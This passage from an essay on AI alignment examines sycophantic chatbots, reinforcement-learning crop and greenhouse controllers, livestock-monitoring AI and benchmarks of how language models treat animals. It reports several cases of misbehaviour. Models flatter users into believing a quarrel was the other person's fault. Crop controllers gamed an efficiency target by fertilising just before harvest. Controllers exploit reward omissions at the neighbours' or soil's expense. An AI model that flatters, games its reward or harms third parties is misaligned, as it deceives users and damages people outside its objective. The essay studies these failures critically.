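OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would catch some cases where users like a response that doesn't benefit them. For example, a person who followed bad advice may regret it a month later. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, not benefit. If the model persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may stay satisfied for years even if it wasn't.

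To test whether people want flattery when they recognise it, researchers could repeat Cheng and colleagues' live conversations and tell half the participants, before they rate the model, that it had instructions to take their side. If those participants no longer prefer the flattery, people liked it because they mistook it for a fair opinion. If they still prefer it, their preference is closer to what Gabriel calls an informed preference, and the paternalism objection becomes much stronger. Researchers could also ask people beforehand whether they want to hear about their mistakes, then see whether they give lower ratings to replies that mention them.

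Neither test measures whether a model serves the user's interests. Measuring that requires outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the model, such as whether a business made money, whether a student passed, or whether the other person in a quarrel also says it is settled. A trial could randomly assign people to a flattering, neutral or candid adviser for several months and compare these outcomes. The trial would need to be very large to detect rare harms such as delusions, so reports of individual cases would still matter.

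Researchers could then show people in the same trial how things had turned out and ask them again which adviser they would choose. Suppose that 60% of users prefer the flattering adviser straight after the conversation, but only 35% do a year later, once they have seen the results (the numbers are invented). The drop of 25 percentage points would roughly estimate how much of the adviser's popularity depended on users not knowing the results. There would be little reason to overrule the remaining 35% if they had done as well as everyone else. If they had done worse, what they wanted would differ from what was good for them by that measure, and a developer would have to decide which to serve.

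## Fertiliser and greenhouse controllers rewarded for profit

A controller that decides how much to fertilise a field can learn from the crop's profit, so it can't earn reward by flattering anyone. It may earn the farmer a good profit and still pollute the neighbours' wells, so it can have direct alignment without social alignment. Designers usually publish the reward as a formula, which makes it easy to see what they left out.

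### Learning to farm in a simulator

In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to grow maize in DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator. Training in real fields would be far too slow because each attempt takes a season. On each simulated day, the controller receives 28 numbers describing the weather, soil and crop. One of them is nitrate leaching, the amount of nitrate that water washes down out of the soil. The controller then picks one of 25 actions, which combine 0 to 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare with 0 to 24 litres of water per square metre.

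Over the season, the reward adds up to

w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen − w₃ × water − w₄ × leached nitrate

The costs arrive day by day, but the yield only counts at harvest, so on the day itself spreading fertiliser looks like a pure loss. To get round this, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

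r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the day's reward, s′ is the next day's state, and the maximum is over the next day's actions. Suppose that 40 kg of nitrogen costs $32, and that the network expects $1,300 from tomorrow onwards if the controller spreads it and $1,200 if not. Spreading is then worth −32 + 0.99 × 1,300 = $1,255, and waiting is worth $1,188, so the controller spreads.

The discount factor of 0.99 makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. A dollar of grain 100 days away counts as only 37 cents, so even the controller trained for profit learns a goal slightly different from the season's profit.

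### The same two plans under two rewards

For profit, Tao and colleagues set the four weights to 0.158, 0.79, 1.1 and 0. The first three are approximate prices in dollars, and leaching costs nothing. For a reward that also counts pollution, they used 0.2, 1, 1 and 5. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 240 | 160 |
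| Water (L/m²) | 200 | 180 |
| Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | 60 | 15 |

The profit reward prefers Plan A:

A: 0.158 × 10,000 − 0.79 × 240 − 1.1 × 200 = 1,170

B: 0.158 × 9,200 − 0.79 × 160 − 1.1 × 180 = 1,129

The second reward prefers Plan B:

A: 0.2 × 10,000 − 240 − 200 − 5 × 60 = 1,260

B: 0.2 × 9,200 − 160 − 180 − 5 × 15 = 1,425

Plan B costs the farmer $41 a hectare and keeps 45 kg of nitrate out of the groundwater. It would be the more profitable plan if the farmer had to pay more than 92 cents for each kilogram leached.

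Multiplying all the weights in the second reward by 0.79 converts them to dollars, with maize at $0.158 as before. Nitrogen still costs $0.79, leaching costs $3.95 a kilogram, and water costs $0.79 instead of $1.10. So the designers added a steep charge for pollution and made water 28% cheaper.

### What the controllers learned

Tao and colleagues also tried three variations on the profit reward, in which water was free, nitrogen was free, or nitrogen cost twice as much. These are the results for Florida, where standard practice means following a production guide for local farmers:

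| Reward | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | about −14,000 |
| Double nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
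| With leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

And these are for Zaragoza in Spain, where standard practice comes from surveys of farmers:

| Reward | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 250 | 752 | 4 | 10,990 | 712 |
| Profit | 240 | 330 | 0 | 10,477 | 1,103 |
| Free water | 200 | 1,068 | 6 | 10,923 | 393 |
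| Free nitrogen | 10,640 | 324 | 0 | 10,626 | −7,083 |
| Double nitrogen price | 120 | 336 | 0 | 9,601 | 1,053 |
| With leaching | 200 | 390 | 0 | 10,589 | 1,086 |

The profit column uses ordinary prices throughout. The controllers trained for profit earned 45% more than standard practice in Florida and 55% more in Spain. In Florida they also cut nitrate leaching by 83%, although their reward didn't include it. Farmers pay for the fertiliser that washes away as nitrate, so a controller that saves money by wasting less of it also helps the neighbours, as the wheat grower did by moving from 200 kg to 160 kg.

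Adding leaching to the reward did not improve results further. In Spain, the profit controller had already eliminated leaching. In Florida, the controller trained on the new reward leached slightly more than the profit controller and scored lower on that reward, with 1,651 points against 1,673. Tao and colleagues warn that the policies they evaluated may not be the best ones from training. The cheaper water may also have contributed, since the leaching controller irrigated more at both sites.

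The free-nitrogen controller in Florida spread almost 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare, equivalent to applying the maximum dose on more than 120 days. Its maize yield was only 13 kg higher than the profit controller's, but the reward did not penalise the extra nitrogen because it was free.

All of these results come from simulations that used a single year's weather at each site. A production guide has to work in any year, so part of the controllers' advantage may come from being trained and tested on the same season.

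A real farmer also can't easily measure 16 of the 28 numbers, including leaching. Controllers trained from scratch on only the other 12 learned to apply no water or fertiliser. Tao and colleagues solved this by training a second network to copy the first controller's decisions from the 12 available numbers. In Florida, the second network earned $1,408, about 1% less than the first controller. With realistic errors in five of the measurements, its average profit fell to $1,185, still above standard practice. But the standard deviation was $422, so it probably did worse than standard practice in a fair number of the 400 test runs.

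### Nitrous oxide

A reward that includes leaching still omits other ways nitrogen leaves a field. Soils treated with nitrogen fertiliser also emit nitrous oxide, a potent greenhouse gas that DSSAT doesn't simulate. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) warn that practices that reduce leaching may not reduce nitrous oxide and can increase it. The team, led from the University of Iowa, trained a separate model on field measurements from Michigan to predict nitrous oxide emissions, then added the prediction to the reward.

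| Reward counts | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching only | 11,190 | 140 | 0.0009 | 0.314 |
| Nitrous oxide only | 10,549 | 140 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 0.175 | 0.251 |

Counting both leaching and nitrous oxide in the reward lowered nitrous oxide emissions by 20% compared with counting leaching alone. However, each result comes from a single simulated season. By the published figures, the leaching-only controller would have scored about 1,307 points on the combined reward, more than the 1,272 scored by the controller trained on that reward. Training therefore didn't find the best policy for the combined reward, and the lower emissions may be partly luck. The gas model is also rough, because all its field data came from one fertiliser rate and the team estimated the effect of other rates with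 a formula.

A controller can still increase a harm that its reward penalises. When Wang and colleagues retrained theirs for warmer weather, it used far less nitrogen and water than one trained only on the weather of 2012, but nitrous oxide emissions were about 0.1 kg per hectare higher. At 100 points per kilogram, that lowered the score by about 10 points, which the savings elsewhere easily outweighed. The team also notes that its reward leaves out soil health.

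### The soil's own nitrogen

*Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a controller trained on a reward with a leaching penalty can deplete the soil. The researchers, working at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, simulated winter wheat and compared several rewards over 39 years of Dutch weather. Their main measure was the nitrogen surplus, the nitrogen entering the field in fertiliser, seed and rain minus the nitrogen in the harvested grain. A large surplus tends to pollute, while a negative one means the crop is using up the soil's reserves.

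| Reward | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Nitrogen surplus (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 290 | 120 | 9.93 | 1,490 |
| Extra yield minus fertiliser | 210 | 50 | 9.61 | 1,460 |
| Yield minus fertiliser and leaching | 140 | −11 | 9.05 | 1,390 |
| Nitrogen efficiency | 190 | 27 | 9.43 | 1,440 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 53 | 9.61 | 1,490 |

These figures are medians. The reward with the leaching penalty used Tao and colleagues' weights for yield, nitrogen and leaching. Under it, the controller cut fertiliser so far that in a typical year the grain removed more nitrogen than the field received, although the uncertainty range includes a small surplus. The harm falls mainly on the farmer, in later seasons that the reward doesn't cover. A penalty meant to protect other people therefore led the controller to fail to serve its user's long-term interest.

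The profit reward had the opposite effect, using 70 kg more fertiliser than standard practice for the same median profit. Prices are one likely reason a profit reward saved nitrogen in Florida but wasted it here. A kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of maize in Tao and colleagues' reward, but only as much as 1.1 kg of wheat in the Dutch one, which is closer to the free-nitrogen case.

Baja and colleagues designed the efficiency reward to avoid both problems. It counts yield only if the surplus is between 0 and 40 kg and the grain contains between 50% and 90% as much nitrogen as the field received. The controller's surplus was half that of standard practice, with no statistically clear loss of profit, but it depleted the soil in 10 of the 39 years.

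Early versions gamed the efficiency target by holding back nitrogen for most of the season and then fertilising just before harvest. The researchers stopped this by allowing fertiliser only between the crop's emergence and flowering. In a related result, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a system rewarded even slightly for a step towards its goal may stay at that step and never reach the goal. Nitrogen efficiency is likewise only a means to clean water and fertile soil, although a crop controller can't stay at one step for long because the season ends.

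### Must an omission end badly?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about rewards that leave things out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a system optimises a reward that counts only some of them. The result needs four main assumptions:

- The person's welfare rises with every attribute.
- Attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always frees something to raise another.
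- The reward rises with every attribute it counts and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps going until the reward is as high as it can get.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward counts, so it would not have settled.

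A second theorem gives conditions under which this is disastrous. Suppose that any state of the world far enough from the current one is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u is closed and bounded for every u.) Then optimisation eventually reduces the person's welfare to any given level or below, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

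Suppose a farm is scored on income, crop quality, clean groundwater and soil fertility. Welfare is the sum of the four scores, and limited resources mean their squares can add up to at most 100. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. A controller rewarded only for income and crop quality would raise both to 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, reducing welfare to 14.1. The loss stops there because no score in this example can go below zero.

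The fertiliser experiments only partly meet the assumptions, because letting more nitrate leach doesn't always free up something that raises profit. In Florida, the free-nitrogen controller showed that 6,205 kg could leach, but the profit controller let only 36 kg leach because any more would have wasted money. Training was also incomplete, since two controllers scored lower on their own rewards than controllers trained on different ones.

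Soil nitrogen fits the theorem better. A kilogram of nitrogen that the crop takes from the soil can replace one the farmer would have bought, and the season ends before the poorer soil lowers the reward. The theorem doesn't predict these controllers' overall behaviour well, but it is a good guide to which omissions from the reward are dangerous, namely those a controller can exploit for profit. Such omissions should matter more as controllers improve, because once a controller has removed the waste from standard practice, it can raise profit further only through trade-offs like the one between Plans A and B.

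Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that every gain in a suitable reward is a real gain. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward to count whatever matters most at the time. Revising the reward reliably helps only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. A farmer could test the soil after every harvest and adjust the weights, but nitrate can take years to reach a deep well, and by then the correction would be late.

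### Greenhouses run for profit

Controllers have grown real crops in greenhouses. Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* invites teams from around the world to run its high-tech greenhouses with their algorithms, partly because skilled growers are scarce. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes the second edition, which used six greenhouse compartments.

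In the third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, the crop was lettuce and the algorithms weighed income against costs to maximise net profit, as *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* explains. Teams first competed in a simulator that applied a fixed profit formula. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025), by the team that came second of 46 in that part, notes that keeping the greenhouse warm grows bigger lettuces, but the heating can cost more than the lettuces earn. In the real greenhouses, the American team Koala won without LED lamps and saved heat and carbon dioxide, according to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

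The fourth edition, in 2024, used dwarf tomatoes. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) reports that team IDEAS, from Zhejiang University in China, made the highest profit. According to HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, the team fitted 40 pots per square metre, more than any other, and all five teams had positive net revenue. These results are better evidence than a simulation that such controllers can work, but each team grew only one crop, so a good result could be due to luck rather than a good algorithm.

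Other developers report larger gains. *IGrow* (2021) describes a pilot in real tomato greenhouses in which the controller beat expert growers by 10% on yield and 93% on net profit. A small increase in yield can produce a large increase in profit when costs are close to revenue. For example, a grower who sells $100 of tomatoes and spends $88 makes a profit of $12. Selling 10% more at the same cost raises the profit to $22, an increase of 83%.

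The costs in a profit score depend on what growers pay for. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021), for example, defines profit as sales minus the cost of electricity, heat, carbon dioxide, water and crop maintenance. The formula counts the carbon dioxide that growers buy to speed up plant growth, but has no separate charge for the carbon dioxide that leaves through the vents or the boiler's chimney. Koala's win shows that profit can reward thrift when a resource has a price, as it did with nitrogen in Florida. To reward anything without a price, the organisers have to add it to the score. In the fourth edition, teams could earn extra points for good decisions on biological pest control, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Teams from around the world tackle autonomous dwarf tomato cultivation in Bleiswijk*.

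### Extra terms, hard limits and fees

The easiest remedy for a designer is to add terms to the reward. *NDRL* (2025), a controller for cotton, still rewards yield but adds penalties based on stress. A designer could add penalties for pollution in the same way. But a farmer who follows Plan B gives up $41 a hectare and gets nothing back, so a farmer short of money has a good reason to switch to a controller without the penalty. Voluntary terms are more promising where they cost little, as with the efficiency reward for Dutch wheat.

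Hard limits work regardless of the farmer's goodwill. *To Measure or Not* (2025), which also trains a controller for winter wheat, notes that Dutch rules limit how much nitrogen farmers may apply. A limit of 180 kg would rule out Plan A, and a designer can enforce it by removing larger doses from the controller's options. The limit also protects the neighbours against errors in the weights.

However, the amount of fertiliser is a poor measure of the damage. Baja and colleagues' efficiency controller applied a median of 190 kg on both clay and sandy soil, but the field lost 0.4 kg of nitrogen on clay and 96 kg on sand. A single limit on fertiliser would be needlessly strict on clay or far too lax on sand.

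Limiting the surplus itself would be more precise, but Baja and colleagues had little success with this. They trained the profit controller with limits on surplus and efficiency, using a penalty that grows for as long as the controller breaks them:

new penalty = old penalty + step size × expected violations

The controller still ended up with a surplus of 120 kg, three times the limit. The researchers blame the network that had to predict the violations, because its predictions were poor. As printed, their formulas also count a violation when the field is inside the target range. This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in the software would explain the result too.

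The third remedy is to charge the farmer a tax or fee for the damage. In the formula, a fee on leaching works exactly like the weight w₄, but the farmer owes it whichever controller they use, so they gain nothing by switching off the penalty. A controller with only direct alignment would then protect the neighbours because doing so is profitable. The fee addresses the conflict of interest that Korinek and Balwit see behind most social misalignment.

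In the wheat example, a fee of 80 cents per kilogram of nitrogen would lower the farmer's best choice to 140 kg, the best amount once the neighbours are counted. For each hectare, the farmer would lose $8 by cutting back and pay $112 in fees, so farmers might oppose it. The government could return the money as an equal payment for every hectare. Farmers would still have an incentive to use less, since the payment wouldn't depend on how much they spread.

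A fee also has to be charged on the right thing. Tao and colleagues' doubled nitrogen price works like a tax on fertiliser. In Florida it cut nitrogen use by 20% but leaching by only about 1 kg, because the profit controller had already removed most of the waste. In Spain, where there was no leaching to prevent, it halved nitrogen use and lowered the yield by 8%. A fee on leaching would avoid this, but few farmers can measure leaching. A fee on a simulator's estimate of leaching would reward controllers that exploit the simulator's errors.

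A fee on the nitrogen surplus looks like the best compromise, because an inspector can estimate most of the surplus from fertiliser receipts and grain sales. In the Dutch study, the profit controller earned €50 more per hectare than the efficiency controller but left 93 kg more surplus nitrogen. Judging by these medians, a fee above about €0.54 per kilogram would have made the efficiency controller more profitable.

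Such a fee wouldn't stop a farmer from depleting the soil, since a negative surplus costs nothing. A farmer who owns the land has some reason to prevent this, but a tenant about to leave has much less. The fee also wouldn't fully reflect differences between soils or the harm to fish in polluted rivers. I would also keep a hard limit where a field drains into a drinking-water well, because if the fee were too low, the controller could keep polluting the well at a profit.

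## AI in livestock farming: the farmer's goals and the animals' welfare

Farmers increasingly use sensors and AI to watch and manage their animals, a practice called smart or precision livestock farming. It can improve the animals' health, but it can also make it cheaper to keep them in worse conditions. Farm animals can't complain, vote or sue, as neighbours can when a farm pollutes their wells, though the farmer's decisions affect the animals far more.

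### What the sensors detect

Marian Stamp Dawkins, an emeritus professor of animal behaviour at Oxford, reviewed the technology in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021). Her examples include these:

| Animal | What the system measures | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy cows | Gait, leg movements, weight on each foot, sound of footfalls | Lameness |
| Cattle and pigs | Coughing | Respiratory disease |
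| Pigs | Tail position | Tail-biting |
| Sheep | Facial expressions of pain | Foot rot, udder infection |
| Chickens | Sneezing | Respiratory disease |
| Chickens | Movement of the whole flock | Leg damage and lameness |

Other sensors track the temperature, humidity and ammonia in a shed, and some systems adjust the feed or climate automatically. A cough detector only has to tell a cough from other noises, so any conflict between the farmer's goals and the animal's welfare arises later, when someone decides what to do about the cough. The designer of a system that controls feed or ventilation must choose its goal, which may be growth, profit or welfare.

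Dawkins defines good welfare as being healthy and having what one wants. Sensors detect illness much better than they detect what an animal wants. For example, a cow's eyes cool when a farmer confines her to trim her feet, but also when she gets especially tasty food. A system that treated cooler eyes as a sign of distress would wrongly flag cows that had just been given food they like.

Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming* that badly designed wearable sensors can injure animals. Cameras avoid that problem, but Willems, Canon and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrated Welfare Monitoring in Laying Hens* that few egg farms use them to monitor welfare.

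### A camera system for broiler chickens

Dawkins's *Smart farming & artificial intelligence* describes OPTICFLOCK, a system that monitors broilers (chickens raised for meat) using cheap security cameras connected to a small computer on the farm. The computer compares successive video frames to estimate optical flow, which is how fast the pattern of light and dark is moving in each part of the picture, without identifying individual birds.

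The system summarises these speeds with four numbers. The mean is the average speed, and the variance measures how much speeds differ across the picture. Skew shows whether the unusual speeds are mostly fast or mostly slow, and kurtosis shows how extreme they are. Suppose all ten parts of one picture move at speed 5, while in another, nine move at 4 and one at 14. The mean is 5 in both, but the variance is 0 in the first and 9 in the second.

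For *Optical flow, flock behaviour and broiler chicken welfare*, researchers filmed 74 commercial flocks throughout their lives, 31 in the UK and 43 in Switzerland. They compared the four measures of movement with each flock's death rate and with hockburn, a leg sore caused by sitting on dirty litter. Movement correlated with both outcomes when the researchers combined each day's data with the data from all previous days. Another version of the abstract, titled *Optical flow, behaviour and broiler chicken welfare in the UK and Switzerland*, adds that differences between flocks appeared within the first few days of life.

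OPTICFLOCK gives farmers a continuous readout, so they can inspect the shed and act while the birds are still alive. This is useful because most checks on broilers' welfare take place after slaughter, as Dawkins points out in *Automated assessment of health and welfare in commercial broiler chicken flocks*. Most responses apply to the whole flock, because farmers set feed, medicine, lighting and drinker height for all the birds together.

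A farmer can't judge from a correlation how far to trust a warning. Suppose 10 out of 100 flocks develop a serious leg problem, and the system flags 8 of these and 9 of the 90 healthy flocks. Only 8 of its 17 warnings would be right. That would justify a walk through the shed, but not medicating 30,000 birds. In *The benefits of smart farming*, Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues (2025) claim that automated measurements of flock behaviour give earlier and more accurate indications of welfare. According to Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers*, the researchers envisage using these measurements alongside farmers' own assessments.

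Gebhardt-Henrich, Stratmann and Dawkins (2021), in *Groups and Individuals*, tested samples of birds separately and found that flock movement correlated with individual behaviour, so flock data can also reveal something about individual birds. Dawkins (2024), in *Active walking in broiler chickens*, proposes sustained walking without defects as a starting point for automatic welfare assessment. Such walking is a good proxy for healthy legs, but a bird can walk well in a bare shed with little else it wants.

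### Where the farmer's interest and the animal's part

Detecting disease early usually helps both the farmer and the animals. Fewer birds suffer, and the farmer saves money because a healthy flock turns feed into meat more efficiently and needs fewer antibiotics.

The farmer's financial interests conflict with the animal's welfare when treatment costs more than the animal is worth. Suppose treating a lame animal costs $50. A farmer would gain by treating a cow worth $1,500 but not a chicken worth $5, even though the chicken may be in just as much pain. Poultry World's *Active walking in broiler chickens* gives a similar reason why dairy farms are ahead in monitoring individual animals. Each cow contributes a significant share of the herd's income, whereas one broiler house commonly holds 20,000 to 50,000 birds. Better cameras could make lame chickens cheaper to find, but the farmer would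 still have little financial reason to treat them.

Growth rate is a harder problem. *Dynamics of changes in broiler spatial distribution induced by a robot* reports that a broiler grows from about 50 grams to over 3 kg in 42 days, and links poor welfare mainly to fast growth, crowding and bare surroundings. It cites rates of walking problems at slaughter from 3% to 27%, which would be 900 to 8,100 birds in a house of 30,000. A camera can count these birds, but the farmer chose a fast-growing breed before the flock arrived, and a controller that can only change the lighting and ventilation can't reverse that choice.

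### Will healthier sheds become more crowded?

Aeon's *How to reduce the ethical dangers of AI-assisted farming* presents the argument of smart farming's optimists that people aren't vigilant enough to detect everything themselves, and that AI can help farmers give their animals better lives. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) found that developers had so far focused more on health and welfare than on increasing production.

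Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, and his research assistant Tse Yip Fai expect the opposite result in the long run. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Tse and Singer, 2023), they argue that better disease control lets farmers keep animals closer together, which lowers the price of meat. People then buy more, and farmers raise more animals. The finding by Rowe and colleagues doesn't count against this argument, because the crowding depends on better health.

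An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each bird would earn the farmer 60 cents if no birds fell ill, and that disease costs more per bird as the shed gets more crowded. With d birds per square metre,

profit per square metre = d × (60 − c × d) cents

where c measures how easily disease spreads. Monitoring lowers c from 2 to 1.5:

| | Birds per m² | Disease cost per bird | Profit per m² |
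|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring, most profitable density | 15 | 30 cents | $4.50 |
| Monitoring, same density | 15 | 22.5 cents | $5.63 |
| Monitoring, most profitable density | 20 | 30 cents | $6.00 |

If the farmer maximises profit, crowding cancels the whole health gain and each bird has a quarter less space. In this model, birds would keep half of the gain if monitoring prevents an illness that crowding doesn't affect. A limit of 15 birds would let them keep all of it in either case, and the farmer in the table would still earn $1.13 more per square metre than without monitoring.

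Tse and Singer say that better disease control has led to higher stocking densities in the past. That makes their prediction about monitoring plausible, but farms that install cameras today may also face density limits or buyers who demand more space. A better test would compare changes in stocking density on farms that adopt monitoring with changes on similar farms that don't.

The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. In a 2022 paper quoted in the forum post *AI ethics*, Singer and Tse call it unethical for companies to make factory farming more resilient. In their slides, they recommend using AI to develop plant-based and cultivated meat instead. But if people keep eating chicken for decades, rejecting disease monitoring would leave many birds ill in the hope of sparing later ones.

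### How language models treat farm animals

Farmers can also ask a chatbot how to manage their animals. AnimalHarmBench, presented in 2025, was an early test of whether chatbots' answers increase the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* criticises the original for penalising answers that could help people break the law, even to rescue animals, while treating intensive farming as neutral. A chatbot could therefore help plan a crowded but legal shed without losing points.

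The successor, now called ANIMA, scores a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives. Its scores also depend on disputed moral views. One question is whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar for its role in the ecosystem, and the AI judge marked this as prejudice, though a conservationist could reasonably have given the same answer.

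Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models for speciesism, which is discrimination against a being because of its species. They gave the models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. Someone who thinks wearing leather is acceptable wouldn't consider the 34% figure a failure.

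Another of their experiments shows more directly that four models treated species differently. When asked to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models did so neutrally or approvingly 59% of the time. They refused or objected 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. This difference matches Western customs better than it matches any obvious difference in the animals' capacity to suffer.

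Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, used questions closer to what a farmer might ask. In one, a user separates calves from their mothers 24 hours after birth, but a consultant recommends doing it at birth to save labour. The question doesn't mention welfare. The researchers scored whether a model raised welfare unprompted, then asked for its view and argued against that view for three turns.

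They ran about 1,088 such conversations with each of seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.37 and 0.58 for raising welfare unprompted. For maintaining a view under pressure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76, GPT-5.5 0.66 and Gemini Flash Lite came last with 0.31. Scores for maintaining a view averaged 0.60 in conversations about companion animals, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates.

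The situations also differed between groups, which could explain much of that ranking. When only the species changed within a scenario, the average difference was just 0.027. But some of these swaps were between similar animals, such as crayfish and shrimp, so a larger bias could have gone undetected.

The ranking of models is also uncertain. A Claude model wrote the scenarios, and one AI judge scored Claude Opus 4.7 while another scored the rest. Three human experts agreed only weakly about Opus 4.7's answers, and on average rated its steadiness 0.27 points lower than the AI judge did. The test also rewards a model for keeping its position even if the farmer has given it a good reason to change. A dairy farmer may know something about the herd that the model doesn't, whereas a user who insists that traffic lights weigh cars is wrong.

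### Training a model to consider animals

Further training can raise such scores, but the improvement may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, while a copy trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. The comparison is uneven, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as much text to learn from as the answers gave the copy.

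After 5,000 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company's own fine-tuning could therefore undo much of the developer's work, as with refusals. The 77% may also be too high, because the same Gemini model wrote the documents and judged the answers.

The documents also consistently presented concern for welfare as a route to efficiency and innovation. That is often true of disease prevention, but a model that learned it too broadly might tell a farmer that giving birds more space always pays, which would be wrong in the density example. An honest adviser has to be able to say when better welfare will cost money.

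Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that AI safety frameworks put human welfare first and neglect speciesism. The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models address harm to third parties, but they don't settle how much a hen's interests should count against a farmer's lawful request. If OpenAI treated a broiler farm like the tobacco company in its own example, the model would write the business plan and leave the limit on stocking density to the law.

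### Who can set a limit for the animals?

Animals can't give instructions, but experiments can show what they want. Dawkins describes broilers that spend more time on platforms than on bar perches and dairy cows that push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush. These revealed preferences have the limits that Gabriel describes, and an animal can choose only among the options people offer it. People still have to decide how much an animal's preferences should count.

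Farmers know their animals best and deal with the consequences of their decisions every day. But a farmer who gives birds more room when others don't has higher costs, while competitors sell cheaper meat. A welfare limit that depends on each farmer's goodwill is therefore hardest to maintain where profit margins are smallest.

A company that supplies the AI system could refuse to recommend stocking densities above some limit, but its customers are farmers, who can switch to a supplier with no such limit. Nobody has authorised the company to decide how much animals matter, either. It has a better claim to set standards of honesty, such as requiring the system to show welfare separately from profit and tell the farmer when a recommendation improves one but worsens the other.

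Retailers and restaurant chains can set conditions for all their suppliers and pay the cost of meeting them. McDonald's and the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research launched a $4 million programme in 2019 that helped fund OPTICFLOCK. A McDonald's manager called the ability to demonstrate better welfare "a potential differentiator in a commodity market". Support from buyers could give farmers a reason to use a technology when, as Dawkins warns, it doesn't pay for itself. But a buyer's standard protects only the animals that the company buys, and the company can drop the standard if customers stop caring about welfare.

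Legislators have the strongest claim to set the minimum welfare standard. They answer to people who disagree about animals, and their rules bind every farmer in the country, so no farmer can undercut domestic competitors by ignoring them. The UK Government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* cites a survey in which 85% of UK adults agreed that people have a moral duty to safeguard animal welfare, though this doesn't show how much they would pay for better welfare. FTB Chambers' *Barking up the Right Tree* reports that the government plans to consult on phasing out the cages that supply just over 20% of UK shell eggs, and to explore replacing or restricting the crates that confine sows with their piglets. Stricter rules could move production abroad unless they also cover imports.

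Cameras could eventually let the law limit lameness directly, as well as density. That would reward farmers for any method of keeping birds healthy, including choosing slower-growing breeds. But a farmer could improve a flock's walking score by killing the lamest birds before an inspection, so the law would have to count those birds too.

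## Models and agents tuned or told to sell

Controllers for fields and chicken sheds harm neighbours and animals as a side effect, but an AI that sells things may earn more by deceiving the people it deals with. Some researchers have looked for such deception by fine-tuning language models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Others have put AI agents in charge of small shops, real or simulated, and told them to make money.

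### Training on an audience's choices

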